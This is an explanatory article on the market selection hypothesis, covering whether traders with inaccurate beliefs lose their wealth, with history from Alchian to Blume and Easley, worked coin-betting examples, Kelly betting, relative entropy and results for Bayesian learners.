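# The market selection hypothesis: whether traders with inaccurate beliefs lose all their wealth

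## What the hypothesis claims and where it came from

The market selection hypothesis holds that when people with different forecasts trade with one another for a long time, wealth moves from those who forecast badly to those who forecast well, until the bad forecasters own next to nothing. Economists have used the idea since the 1950s to defend models in which every firm maximises profit and every investor holds correct beliefs. More recently they have tried to prove it, and have found that it holds under some conditions and fails under others.

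In the simplest case, two people bet on a coin. Ann thinks the coin is fair, and Ben thinks it lands heads 70% of the time. Before each toss, they can trade tickets that pay one dollar if the coin lands heads. At any price between 50 and 70 cents, Ben wants to buy and Ann wants to sell, and at 60 cents each expects to gain ten cents per ticket. If the coin is fair, Ben loses an average of ten cents per ticket at that price. If he buys the same number of tickets before every toss without adding outside money, he will eventually run out.

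But Ben doesn't have to bet that way. He can stake less as he gets poorer, or spend less than Ann and save the difference, and he may also earn wages. The price can also change, because while Ben holds most of the money, his demand pushes the price up towards 70 cents and he overpays by more. Supporters of the hypothesis claim that the worse forecaster must still go broke, or at least that his share of the wealth must shrink towards zero.

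### From firms to investors

Darwin credited the economist Malthus with inspiring him, but economists took about a century to apply natural selection to economics, according to *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008). They did so in a dispute about firms. Critics of the standard theory pointed out that managers have neither the information nor the tools to work out which decision maximises profit. Its defenders replied that managers don't need to work it out, because firms that happen to act like profit maximisers will grow and the others will shrink.

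Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave a cautious version of this reply. He argued that under uncertainty each action has a range of possible results, so the instruction to maximise profit does not identify which action to take. Survival depends on the actual result: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be later, although no traveller chose with foresight.

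Alchian also saw two limits to the argument. First, a firm only has to be better than its actual competitors to survive, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. Second, survival may be luck. He illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. The fact that a firm has lasted a century is therefore weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started out.

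Later versions made stronger claims. Stephen Enke wrote in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that have optimised "almost or completely", through luck or skill, will survive, so economists may predict as if every firm knew how to maximise its long-run profits. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a business will prosper if its behaviour happens to agree with informed maximisation, and will otherwise lose resources and last only as long as outsiders add more. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) sets these passages side by side. Alchian had claimed that the best of the firms present will survive, whereas Enke and Friedman claimed that the survivors will be close to the best possible, which follows only if a firm that good was there to begin with.

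Tjalling Koopmans raised a different objection in 1957. He wrote that if natural selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists "should postulate that basis itself" rather than the maximisation, which it implies only in certain circumstances. In other words, they should model how firms grow and die, and see what follows. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, did this for an economy in which firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. They found that under reasonable conditions only profit-maximising firms survive, but the economy as a whole does not necessarily come to resemble the textbook one. As some firms grow and others shrink, output changes, which changes prices and the ranking of firms by profitability. In some of their examples, the economy never settles down and keeps wasting resources. This supports Koopmans's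 objection, because it shows that knowing the surviving firms maximise profit is not enough to know how the market behaves.

Firms can also raise money from investors, so a badly run firm can last as long as the investors who overrate it have money to put in. Its survival then depends on whether investors with mistaken expectations lose their wealth. Paul Cootner had already argued in 1964, in a passage about stock prices, that they do. Any group that forecast consistently better than average, he wrote, "would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", which would bring the price closer to the true value.

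Fama (1965), in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, relied on a similar group of people. His sophisticated traders sell when they notice a share price starting to rise above its intrinsic value, which is the value justified by the company's earnings prospects. If there are enough of them, a bubble bursts early or never forms. Fama thought that their resources probably matter more than their number, and that one well-informed and well-funded specialist for each security might be enough. He proposed to identify these traders by whether they consistently beat the market over many periods, since some people will always do very well by chance over a short period. Fama took the specialists' resources as given, whereas Cootner explained how they might acquire them.

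Writers often credit Friedman with this argument about investors too. Blume and Easley call that attribution incorrect in a discussion of how markets predict, although their own 2007 article lists Friedman beside Fama and Cootner. Blume and Easley coined the name "market selection hypothesis" in work they began in 1981. Before then, the argument had persuaded many economists although no one had put it into a formal model. Around 1990, a group of economists published models of noise traders (people who trade on mistaken beliefs or uninformative signals) that gave reasons to doubt it.

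### Rational traders with wrong beliefs

Much of the later work narrows Cootner's question to which traders survive when all of them are rational in the sense economists usually mean.

That sense comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In his theory, a rational person has tastes and a belief, and chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average satisfaction from the possible outcomes, weighted by the person's own probabilities. A belief, or prior, assigns probabilities to all future sequences of events. Ben believes that the tosses are independent and that each lands heads with probability 0.7, so he gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.49. A belief can also allow for learning. Carl thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or biased as Ben supposes, so he gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the first toss. If he sees heads, he gives heads a probability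 of about 0.62 on the second.

A trader can maximise expected utility while holding false beliefs. Ben does this when he pays 60 cents for a ticket that he values at 70. He makes no mistake in logic or arithmetic, but the probabilities he uses are wrong.

Blume and Easley show in their survey that this kind of rationality rules out very little. Any rule, however strange, that turns the record of past events into probabilities for the next one is what Bayes's theorem prescribes for some prior, or starting belief. Even someone who had every forecast Ben ever made could not show that he was irrational without knowing something about his prior. Prices reveal little more, because almost any pattern of prices for simple tickets like Ann and Ben's could arise in a market where everyone maximises expected utility. To get definite predictions, economists also assume that everyone's beliefs are correct,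 which they call rational expectations. This assumption is hard to defend by saying that people learn, because the prior they learn from needs defending too. If the market selection hypothesis were true, economists could assume only that some traders are right.

### The terms of the theory

An Arrow security is a ticket that pays one unit if a particular state occurs next period and nothing otherwise. Ann and Ben's ticket on heads is an Arrow security, and a ticket on tails would be another.

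A market is complete if traders can bet on every future event, directly or by combining assets. A market in coin tosses is complete if traders can buy tickets on heads and on tails before every toss. For example, a ticket that pays a dollar on heads might cost 60 cents before each toss. A trader who wants a dollar if the next two tosses both land heads can then buy six-tenths of a ticket now for 36 cents. If the first toss lands heads, the trader receives 60 cents, which buys a whole ticket on the second. A weather market with only one ticket for "dry" and one for "rain or snow" is incomplete, because two people who agree about the chance of a dry day but disagree about the chances of rain and snow can't bet on their disagreement.

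The discount factor measures a trader's patience. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the trader gives to next period relative to this one. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, satisfaction next year counts for 95% as much as the same satisfaction now, and satisfaction in two years counts for about 90% as much. The discount factor affects survival because patient people save more, and a bad forecaster who saves a lot might outlast a good one who saves little.

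An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no change would make one person better off, by that person's own beliefs and tastes, without making someone else worse off. If Ann and Ben each have 100 dollars and never bet, the arrangement is not Pareto optimal, because both would want to make a small bet at 60 cents. Once they have made every bet they both want, the arrangement is Pareto optimal, even if those bets will ruin Ben. In the complete markets that Blume and Easley study, trade always ends in a Pareto optimal arrangement, so proofs about survival can start from Pareto optimality without tracking who traded what with whom.

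A trader vanishes if their share of consumption goes to zero over time, survives if it does not, and dominates if it goes to one. If Ben's share halves every year, he vanishes, although his share never reaches exactly zero. If his share forever alternates between 1% and 30%, he survives, even if the good spells become very rare. Blume and Easley call a survivor negligible if the fraction of time taken up by good spells goes to zero.

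Relative entropy measures how inaccurate a belief is. For each state, take the logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed one, multiply by the true probability, and add up:

relative entropy = Σ p(s) · ln( p(s) / q(s) )

where p(s) is the true probability of state s and q(s) is the trader's. For Ben and a fair coin this gives 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087. Ann's is zero, as it is for any correct belief and for no other. The figure is the average amount per toss by which Ben's log-probability for what actually happens falls short of Ann's, and the shortfall accumulates. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, Ann will have given that exact sequence a probability about 6,100 times as high as Ben did. In a complete market, where traders buy most of their consumption in the futures they think likely, such ratios turn into ratios of wealth. That is the core of the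 theorem that accurate forecasters win when everyone is equally patient.

### Three claims under one name

*The Market Selection Hypothesis* (Beker 2023) describes a market in which the traders with the most accurate beliefs come to dominate, and prices converge to those of an economy with only these traders in it. The summary of *Market selection* (2020) states that inaccurate forecasters suffer losses and that their beliefs eventually stop affecting prices. Cootner had also claimed that the price would move closer to the true value. These sources contain three distinct claims, any of which can be true while another is false: inaccurate traders vanish, prices become accurate, and inaccurate traders stop affecting prices.

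Prices can remain inaccurate even after the trader with less accurate beliefs has lost nearly all their wealth. Replace Ann with Dora, who thinks that the fair coin lands heads 60% of the time. Her relative entropy is about 0.020, compared with Ben's 0.087, so her beliefs are wrong but more accurate than his. In a worked example by Blume and Easley, traders save the same fraction of their wealth and divide it between the tickets in proportion to their beliefs, which makes the price of a ticket equal to the average belief weighted by wealth. Under these rules, Dora ends up with nearly all the money, so the price of a ticket on heads settles at 60 cents, ten cents too high.

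Prices can also be accurate when no trader loses all their wealth. If two equally rich traders put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%, the same averaging gives a price of 50 cents, which is exactly right for a fair coin. Blume and Easley call this balancing and count it as a separate way a market can predict well. The balance is fragile here, because a run of heads makes the second trader richer and raises the price.

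Prices can differ from probabilities even when every trader knows the probabilities. If a drought would make everyone poor, people will pay extra for a ticket that pays in a drought, so its price will exceed the probability of drought. Blume and Easley avoid this by assuming that the total amount to consume never changes. Then, if all traders share one belief, each ticket's price as a fraction of the combined price of all the tickets equals the probability they give to its state.

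Under the same assumption, that total consumption is fixed, Blume and Easley prove that prices lie close to the beliefs of a trader who consumes nearly all of the total, so traders who vanish also lose their influence on prices. When the total varies, showing that a poor trader has no effect on prices requires a separate proof. A trader with a hundredth of today's consumption might own much of what the economy will produce in a rare crash, and the price of a ticket that pays out in the crash could then still depend on this trader's beliefs.

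Evidence on these claims comes from proofs, calibrated models and observation. A proof shows what must happen if its assumptions hold, but usually only as time goes to infinity, so we can't tell from it whether Ben's ruin would take a year or a thousand years. Economists can estimate the time with a calibrated model, one whose numbers they have matched to real data, but the estimate is only as good as the model. Observations from laboratory markets or trading records show what people actually do, but only over the period recorded. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true probabilities, and a trader who has lasted may just have been lucky.

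## Why accurate forecasters win in complete markets with equal patience

The proofs are easiest to follow in a market with only two states, where every trader has logarithmic utility, meaning that doubling consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction whether the trader is rich or poor. Blume and Easley solve this case in their survey before the general theorem. Here the two states are the sides of a fair coin. Traders can buy tickets on heads and on tails before every toss, so the market is complete. They know that the tosses are independent, and they all have the same discount factor. Ann and Dora start with equal wealth. Ann correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5, and Dora gives it 0.6.

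### One toss at a time

A trader with logarithmic utility consumes a fixed fraction of wealth each period and saves the rest, whatever the prices. The fraction saved equals the discount factor, so Ann and Dora save at the same rate. Each then divides her savings between the two tickets. Suppose a heads ticket costs q, a tails ticket costs 1 − q, and Dora spends a fraction a of her savings S on heads. By her own probabilities, the expected logarithm of her wealth after the toss is

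0.6 · ln( aS / q ) + 0.4 · ln( (1 − a)S / (1 − q) )

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the prices only add terms that don't depend on a. Dora therefore maximises 0.6 · ln(a) + 0.4 · ln(1 − a), which gives a = 0.6. She spends 60% of her savings on heads tickets whether they cost 10 cents or 90. By the same reasoning, Ann spends half of hers.

Suppose Ann and Dora have each saved 50 dollars. Ann spends 25 dollars on each side, and Dora spends 30 on heads and 20 on tails, so together they spend 55 dollars on heads and 45 on tails. The holders of the winning tickets share the 100 dollars at 1 dollar per ticket, so there are 100 tickets of each kind. A heads ticket therefore costs 55 cents, which is the average of Ann's 0.5 and Dora's 0.6, weighted by wealth.

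If the coin lands heads, Dora has 54.55 winning tickets from the 30 dollars she bet, and Ann has 45.45 from her 25 dollars. Dora now owns 54.55% of the wealth, and the next heads ticket costs 55.45 cents. If the coin lands tails, Dora's share falls to 44.44%, and the next heads ticket costs 54.44 cents. Both women then consume the same fraction of their wealth, which leaves their shares unchanged.

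People who bet don't usually buy both sides. But a heads ticket and a tails ticket together pay exactly one dollar, so Dora's position amounts to 44.44 dollars in cash and 10.1 heads tickets, and Ann's to 45.45 dollars in cash and 10.1 tails tickets. These are the bets that the Kelly rule prescribes. The rule tells a gambler to stake whatever maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, write the stake on an event as a fraction of wealth:

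stake = ( p − q ) / ( 1 − q )

where p is the bettor's probability and q is the price. For Dora this is 0.05/0.45, or about 11% of her wealth.

So a bad forecaster can bet less as she gets poorer, as Ben could in the opening example, and her share of the wealth can still shrink. Dora always stakes a fraction of what she has left, so she never runs out of money. But as Ann gets richer, the price of heads tickets drops towards 50 cents, which looks like a better bargain to Dora, so she stakes a larger fraction. When she is down to about a ninth of the total wealth, she stakes 18% of what she has left on each toss.

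### Wealth shares and Bayes's theorem

After a toss, each trader's share of wealth changes by a simple rule:

new share = old share × ( trader's probability of the result ) / ( price of the result )

Wealth shares change in the same way as probabilities under Bayes's theorem. A statistician who thinks the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 50% or 60% gives heads a probability of 0.55. If she sees heads, she raises the probability of the 60% hypothesis to 0.30/0.55, or 54.55%, which is also Dora's share of wealth after heads. That probability and Dora's share remain equal after every later toss, and the price of a heads ticket always equals the statistician's probability of heads. Blume and Easley therefore describe the market as a Bayesian learner, even though Ann and Dora never change their beliefs.

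Dora and Ann face the same price, so it cancels when we divide Dora's wealth by Ann's. Each head multiplies this ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.96, so Dora loses 4% relative to Ann. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the ratio is 0.96 to the power of 50, or about 0.13. Dora then holds about 11.5% of the wealth, and the price has fallen from 55 cents to about 51.1.

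The logarithm of the ratio of Dora's wealth to Ann's falls by an average of 0.0204 per toss, which is Dora's relative entropy. Starting from equal wealth, Dora would therefore typically have a hundredth of Ann's wealth after ln(100)/0.0204 tosses, or about 226. Initial wealth affects only the starting point of this decline. If Ann started with 1% of the wealth instead of half, she would typically draw level with Dora after about 225 tosses.

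Luck can hide this decline for a long time. Dora is still ahead after 100 tosses if at least 56 land heads, which has about a 14% chance of happening. Her chance of being ahead is about 6% after 226 tosses and less than one in a thousand after 1,000. The average ratio of her wealth to Ann's doesn't fall, because 1.2 and 0.8 average to exactly 1. A few sequences with unusually many heads make Dora so rich that they offset the many in which she is nearly ruined. The proofs therefore follow the logarithm of the ratio, which shows what almost always happens, rather than the ratio's average.

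A trader with larger errors falls behind much faster. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture with code, replaces the coin with a random number between 0 and 1. One trader thinks all values are equally likely, and the other expects high values. When the first trader is right, the second falls behind by 0.759 per period, which brings the odds to 1 to 100 in about 6 periods. When the second is right, the first falls behind by 0.344 per period and reaches the same odds in about 13 periods. In 10,000 simulated histories of 100 periods each, the trader with the correct belief ended with essentially all the consumption in both cases.

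With more traders, the price can track the evidence even if nobody changes their mind. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth, each with a fixed belief drawn at random between 0 and 1, over 150 tosses of a fair coin. The price followed the observed frequency of heads. After 15 tosses with 10 heads, the richest bettors were those who put the chance of heads near two-thirds, and the distribution of wealth matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had initially thought every bias of the coin equally likely. Because the coin was fair, most of the bettors who had gained wealth by then held inaccurate beliefs that happened to fit a short record.

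### A guarantee that needs no true probability

So far the coin has had a fixed chance of landing heads. Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a result that requires no such chance, and that holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. They measure a forecaster by log loss: for each event, take the logarithm of one over the probability given to what happened, and add these up. They score the market in the same way, with the price as its probability. Call the market's total loss L and trader i's total loss Lᵢ, and let wᵢ be the trader's initial share of the wealth. Applying the rule for wealth shares again and again gives

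final share = wᵢ · exp( L − Lᵢ )

No one can own more than all the wealth, so the final share is at most 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln( 1 / wᵢ )

This holds for every trader, including whichever one turns out to have forecast best. Over 100 tosses with 50 heads, Ann's loss is 69.31 and the market's is 69.89. The difference is 0.57, within the bound of ln(2), or 0.69. If the best forecaster starts with only a millionth of the wealth, the market's total loss can exceed that person's by at most 13.8, however many events there are. Over 1,000 events, that is 0.014 per event, less than Dora's error adds to her loss on each event.

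The guarantee concerns prices, and it is relative to the traders present. It assumes that everyone follows the Kelly rule, that nobody allows for their own effect on the price, and that wealth stays in the market. The last assumption fails if a bookmaker takes a commission or a winner withdraws the profits. Beygelzimer and colleagues found in simulations, but did not prove, that when some bettors don't follow the rule, wealth still moves according to Bayes's theorem among those who do.

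Many gamblers stake only part of what the Kelly rule prescribes. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a bettor who stakes a fraction λ of the full amount acts exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is λ times her own plus 1 − λ times the price. Suppose Ann already owns most of the wealth, so the price is near 50 cents. If Dora stakes a fifth of the Kelly amount, she bets as if her belief were 52%. Her loss per toss falls from 0.0204 to about 0.0008, so she declines about 25 times more slowly, but she still declines because her remaining error is permanent. When all 100 simulated bettors staked a fifth, wealth stayed more evenly spread, and the price kept swinging with recent outcomes after the frequency of heads had settled.

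A market and a trader can both do nearly as well as the market's best trader, yet the trader can still go broke. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) explains why using regret, a measure computer scientists use to judge learning algorithms. Here, a trader's regret is the amount by which the logarithm of their wealth falls short of what the best fixed split between tickets, chosen with hindsight, would have produced. If 55 of 100 tosses land heads, the best split was 55 to 45. Ann's regret is then 0.501, even though she knows the true probability, and Dora's is 0.515. At every date, the difference between two traders' regrets exactly equals the change in the logarithm of their wealth ratio. The difference here is 0.014, and Dora holds 49.7% of the wealth.

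Easley and colleagues proved that a trader keeps a lasting share of the wealth if and only if the trader's regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. If a trader uses an algorithm whose regret grows with the logarithm of time, and a rival's regret stays bounded, the trader's share of the wealth goes to zero because the small shortfalls add up without limit. Computer scientists would normally count such an algorithm as a success, since its average regret shrinks to zero.

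### The theorem for any attitude to risk

Logarithmic utility makes the arithmetic easy, but the result holds for a much wider class of traders. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among traders who have the same discount factor and choose how much to save, the accurate forecasters prosper most and drive out the inaccurate ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in every Pareto optimal allocation, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives.

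The proof uses an imaginary planner who divides each period's consumption among the traders to maximise a weighted sum of their expected utilities, each computed from that trader's own beliefs. Trade in a complete market leads to a Pareto optimal allocation, and for every such allocation, some set of weights would lead the planner to choose it. QuantEcon derives the same allocation from the planner's problem and from the market.

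Let h be a particular history of the first t tosses. For trader i, write λᵢ for the planner's weight, βᵢ for the discount factor, pᵢ(h) for the probability the trader gave to that history, and cᵢ for consumption after it. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the satisfaction from a little more consumption, and it falls as consumption rises. The planner's best division satisfies

λᵢ · βᵢᵗ · pᵢ(h) · uᵢ′( cᵢ ) = η(h)

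where η(h) is the same number for every trader. If the left side were larger for Ann than for Dora, the planner could do better by moving some consumption in that history from Dora to Ann.

Dividing Dora's equation by Ann's removes η(h):

u′(Dora) / u′(Ann) = ( λ_A / λ_D ) · ( β_A / β_D )ᵗ · p_A(h) / p_D(h)

With equal patience the middle factor is 1, so the ratio of marginal utilities changes only with the probabilities the two women gave to what happened. If 100 tosses produce 50 heads, Ann gave that sequence 7.7 times the probability Dora did, so Dora's marginal utility relative to Ann's is 7.7 times what it was at the start. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is one over consumption, so Ann consumes 7.7 times as much as Dora, and Dora's share is again 11.5%.

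The next step is to take logarithms, divide by t, and let t grow. The planner's weights don't change over time, so their contribution goes to zero. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of heads approaches its true probability, and the average gap between the two log-probabilities approaches the difference in relative entropy. The result is

( 1/t ) · ln( u′(Dora) / u′(Ann) ) → ( ln β_A − I_A ) − ( ln β_D − I_D )

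where I stands for relative entropy. The quantity ln β − I is the trader's survival index. With equal discount factors, the right side is 0.0204, so the ratio of marginal utilities grows without limit at about 2% per toss.

The ratio of Dora's marginal utility to Ann's can grow without limit only if Dora's does or Ann's goes to zero. Ann can never consume more than the total supply, so her marginal utility can't fall below its value at that level. Dora's must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if her consumption goes to zero. The same argument applies to any pair of traders, so everyone whose survival index is below the highest in the market vanishes almost surely, meaning with probability 1. Dora wins in some infinite sequences of tosses, such as those in which 60% land heads in the long run, but together these sequences have probability zero.

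### Why caution doesn't save a bad forecaster

Utility functions appear only on the left side of the equation for the ratio. The right side, which determines whether the ratio grows without limit, contains only weights, discount factors and probabilities. The same traders therefore survive whatever their attitudes to risk, as long as each trader's utility function meets some mild conditions: more consumption is better, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

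Attitudes to risk do affect the speed. Economists often use a family of utility functions in which one number, γ, measures caution. A higher γ means more caution, and γ = 1 gives logarithmic utility. If Ann and Dora have the same γ, the ratio of their consumption is the ratio of their probabilities, raised to the power 1/γ. The table assumes that they start with equal consumption and that total consumption never changes.

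| Caution (γ) | Dora's share of consumption after 100 tosses with 50 heads | Tosses until typical odds reach 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 113 |
| 1 | 11.5% | 226 |
| 2 | 26.5% | 451 |
| 5 | 39.9% | 1,128 |

A cautious Dora places smaller bets against an equally cautious Ann, so each error moves less money. But her bets still lose on average, and any steady loss takes her share to zero as time goes to infinity. In a market that lasts 100 tosses, the difference between a share of 1.7% and one of 39.9% matters more than the fact that both eventually go to zero.

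Accuracy determines who dominates, but caution can reverse the ranking of the traders who lose. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari 2017) gives an example with the beliefs of Ann, Ben and Dora. Dora has logarithmic utility, and Ben, who believes 70%, has γ = 5. If Ben and Dora are alone in the market, Ben vanishes. If Ann joins them, she comes to own nearly everything, and the other two shrink at a rate equal to relative entropy divided by γ, which is 0.0204 per toss for Dora and 0.0872/5, or 0.0174, for Ben. Dora's consumption now goes to zero relative to Ben's, even though he is the worst forecaster of the three.

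### Where the assumptions do their work

The first step of the proof, which derives the planner's equation from trade, relies on complete markets. If Ann can't buy the ticket she needs to bet against Dora's mistake, the market may not reach a Pareto optimal arrangement, and the ratio of marginal utilities need not follow the ratio of probabilities.

Bad forecasters also aren't protected by their wages in complete markets, because they can sell their future income in advance to pay for bets and must then hand it over as it arrives. In Blume and Easley's model, every trader receives some income in every period, forever, yet inaccurate traders still vanish. In the QuantEcon lecture, traders make all their deals once, before the first period, and a background enforcement procedure compels them to deliver. Bankruptcy law seldom lets people pledge their wages so completely, so in practice bad forecasters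 with jobs may keep more than the theorem predicts.

Because traders can sell their future income, their beliefs also affect how wealthy each of them is at the start. In the QuantEcon example, the random number is the first trader's income, and the second trader receives the rest of a fixed total. The second trader expects high numbers, so if the first trader is right, the second overvalues the first trader's income. At market prices, the first trader starts with 59% of the wealth, despite expecting to receive only half of the total income.

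The bound on total resources keeps Ann's marginal utility from going to zero. If the economy grew without limit, Ann's consumption could too, and her marginal utility could fall to zero while Dora's consumption held steady or rose. Total resources must also stay above some positive level, since otherwise Dora's consumption could go to zero along with everyone else's without any fall in her share.

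If the discount factors are equal, the middle factor drops out of the ratio. Otherwise it grows or shrinks by a constant proportion each period, as the typical ratio of probabilities does, and Dora could offset her error with a discount factor about 2% higher than Ann's.

Some less obvious assumptions are that there are finitely many traders and that they live forever. Every trader must give positive probability to anything that can happen, because a trader who bets nothing on the state that occurs loses everything and can't recover. Each trader also takes prices as given, which is more realistic in a large market than in one with only Ann and Dora.

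The argument doesn't require independent tosses. The ratio of marginal utilities depends on the probabilities that the two traders gave to the whole history, whatever process produced it. Suppose it rains tomorrow with probability 0.7 if it rained today and 0.2 if it didn't. Over the long run, it rains on 40% of days. A trader who forecasts 40% every day is right about this frequency but ignores today's weather. Blume and Easley's index for such cases averages the relative entropy after a wet day and after a dry day, weighted by how often each occurs. For this trader it is about 0.128 per day, six times Dora's loss, so typical odds against a rival who uses today's weather correctly reach 1 to 100 in about 36 days.

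When traders' forecasts can change from day to day, it is harder to tell who is more accurate, and part of the 2006 paper got this wrong. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to its theorem on a sufficient condition for a trader to vanish. The condition added up each trader's expected loss in each period, given the past. A trader can have the better sum without giving a higher probability to the whole sequence, and the planner's equation depends on that probability. The counterexample doesn't affect the result for independent tosses and fixed beliefs, because there the law of large numbers applies directly to the probabilities of the sequence. Sandroni's measure, the average loss per period, doesn't lead to wrong conclusions, according to Massari, but it can't detect gaps that grow more slowly than time.

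Massari's 2017 paper corrects the condition by proving a result about prices. With equal discount factors and bounded resources, today's price of a dollar paid after any given history stays within fixed multiples of a weighted average of the traders' probabilities for that history, discounted to today. The weights can be any fixed positive numbers, and changing them affects only the multiples. With logarithmic utility, the price exactly equals the discounted average when the weights are initial wealth shares. For other attitudes to risk, the two are only approximately equal, but close enough to determine who survives. A trader vanishes if and only if the probability the trader gave to the events that occurred becomes negligible compared with this average. Because the average includes all traders, a trader can vanish even if no single rival is consistently more accurate.

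## Who survives when no trader is exactly right, or several are still learning

Suppose that Ann leaves the market, and nobody who remains knows that the coin is fair. Ben still puts the chance of heads at 70%, and a new trader, Eva, puts it at 40%. They are equally patient, have logarithmic utility and can bet on every toss. Eva's relative entropy is 0.020 and Ben's is 0.087. The logarithm of Ben's wealth relative to Eva's therefore falls by an average of 0.067 per toss, so Ben vanishes.

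The price of a heads ticket then settles at 40 cents, just as it settled at Dora's 60 cents when she faced Ben. Blume and Easley prove that if total consumption is fixed and one trader has a higher survival index than all the others, prices almost surely converge to that trader's beliefs.

Selection can even make prices less accurate. If Eva starts with two-thirds of the wealth and Ben with one-third, their errors cancel, and a heads ticket costs exactly 50 cents. After about 59 tosses, Ben typically has a hundredth of Eva's wealth, and the ticket costs about 40.3 cents.

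The least wrong trader isn't always the one whose probability is closest to the true one. If a bent coin lands heads 10% of the time, a trader who believes 2% is off by eight percentage points, and one who believes 20% is off by ten. But the first loses 0.084 per toss and the second only 0.037. The first bets almost nothing on heads, so she loses most of her wealth whenever heads comes up, and the price settles at the second trader's belief, 20 cents.

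### Learners who estimate too much

Ann is now trading again, and the other traders learn from the tosses. Carl initially thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 70% of the time. The probability he gives to any sequence of tosses is the average of its probabilities under these two hypotheses, so it is always at least half of Ann's. If they start with equal wealth, he always has at least half as much as she does, so he survives.

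Traders lose more wealth while learning if they consider a continuous range of possibilities. Finn starts out thinking that every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, he puts the chance of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2). Grace also allows for the chance of heads to depend on the previous toss, so she uses Finn's method to estimate one chance of heads after a head and another after a tail. The coin is fair, and both traders' forecasts converge to 50%.

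The table shows Ann's wealth as a multiple of each of theirs, if all start with equal wealth, half of the tosses land heads, and heads is equally common after heads and after tails. It includes Dora, who always believes 60%, for comparison.

| Tosses | Dora (never learns) | Finn (one parameter) | Grace (two parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 33 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁸⁸ | 80 | 3,200 |
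| 1,000,000 | about 10⁸⁸⁶⁴ | 800 | 318,000 |

After 100 tosses, Finn has done slightly worse than Dora. After that his losses slow down, because his estimate improves. His error after t tosses is typically about 1/(2√t) in size, and for forecasts near 50% relative entropy is about twice the square of the error, so his expected loss on the next toss is about 1/(2t). Adding up these losses gives half the logarithm of t. Each extra parameter adds another such loss. For a learner with d parameters competing against someone who knows the truth,

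ln( Ann's wealth / learner's wealth ) ≈ ( d/2 ) · ln t + constant + luck

where the typical size of the luck term doesn't grow with t. If two learners compete, the one with more parameters falls behind by half the number of extra parameters times ln t. The wealth ratio therefore falls as a power of time. Grace has one extra parameter, so her wealth relative to Finn's falls in proportion to 1/√t. She has about a quarter of his wealth after 100 tosses, a fortieth after 10,000 and a four-hundredth after a million.

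Blume and Easley derive this penalty for Bayesian learners who are equally patient, treat the data as independent draws, and spread their prior smoothly over a region that contains the truth. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) compares a learner like Finn with one like Grace. A better starting guess changes only the constant. If Grace's prior gave the neighbourhood of the truth a thousand times as much weight as Finn's, she would lose that advantage after roughly six million tosses.

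The survival index doesn't reflect this penalty. Both learners have the same index, because their average loss per toss goes to zero, but one of them still vanishes. The eventual price is the same whichever learner survives, since both forecasts converge to the truth. According to *The Market Organism*, a conference draft by Blume and Easley (2006), prices converge at the rate of the traders with fewer parameters, who learn faster.

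Finn's simpler model helps him only because it includes the true process. If each outcome depends on earlier ones, as the weather did in the previous section, his estimate converges to the long-run frequency, and from then on he loses a fixed average amount per period to Grace. In that example he lost 0.128 per day, which within weeks adds up to more than Grace loses by having to estimate an extra parameter.

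### A crowd of people who never learn

A large enough group of stubborn traders can compete with a learner. Massari shows this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each period, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders can see inside the urn, so they always know the true chance of red. Unskilled traders each believe that the chance of red never changes, and there is a continuum of them whose beliefs cover every number between 0 and 1.

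After n draws with r reds, the true chance of red is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is what Finn would forecast. It is also the average of the unskilled traders' beliefs, weighted by how well each has fitted the draws so far. With logarithmic utility, each unskilled trader's share of the group's wealth equals this weight, so the group as a whole bets as if it could see the urn, and neither group vanishes.

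Other attitudes to risk break this balance because they affect saving. Most unskilled traders think the tickets are mispriced. If they are less cautious than logarithmic traders (γ below 1), they save more to exploit what they see as bargains, and the unskilled group's share of consumption grows at the skilled traders' expense. Suppose γ is 0.5, each group starts with half of the consumption, and half of the balls drawn are red. The skilled traders' share falls to about 15% after 100 draws and 1.7% after 10,000, even though they are right every time. If γ is above 1, the unskilled traders save less, and the skilled traders take over.

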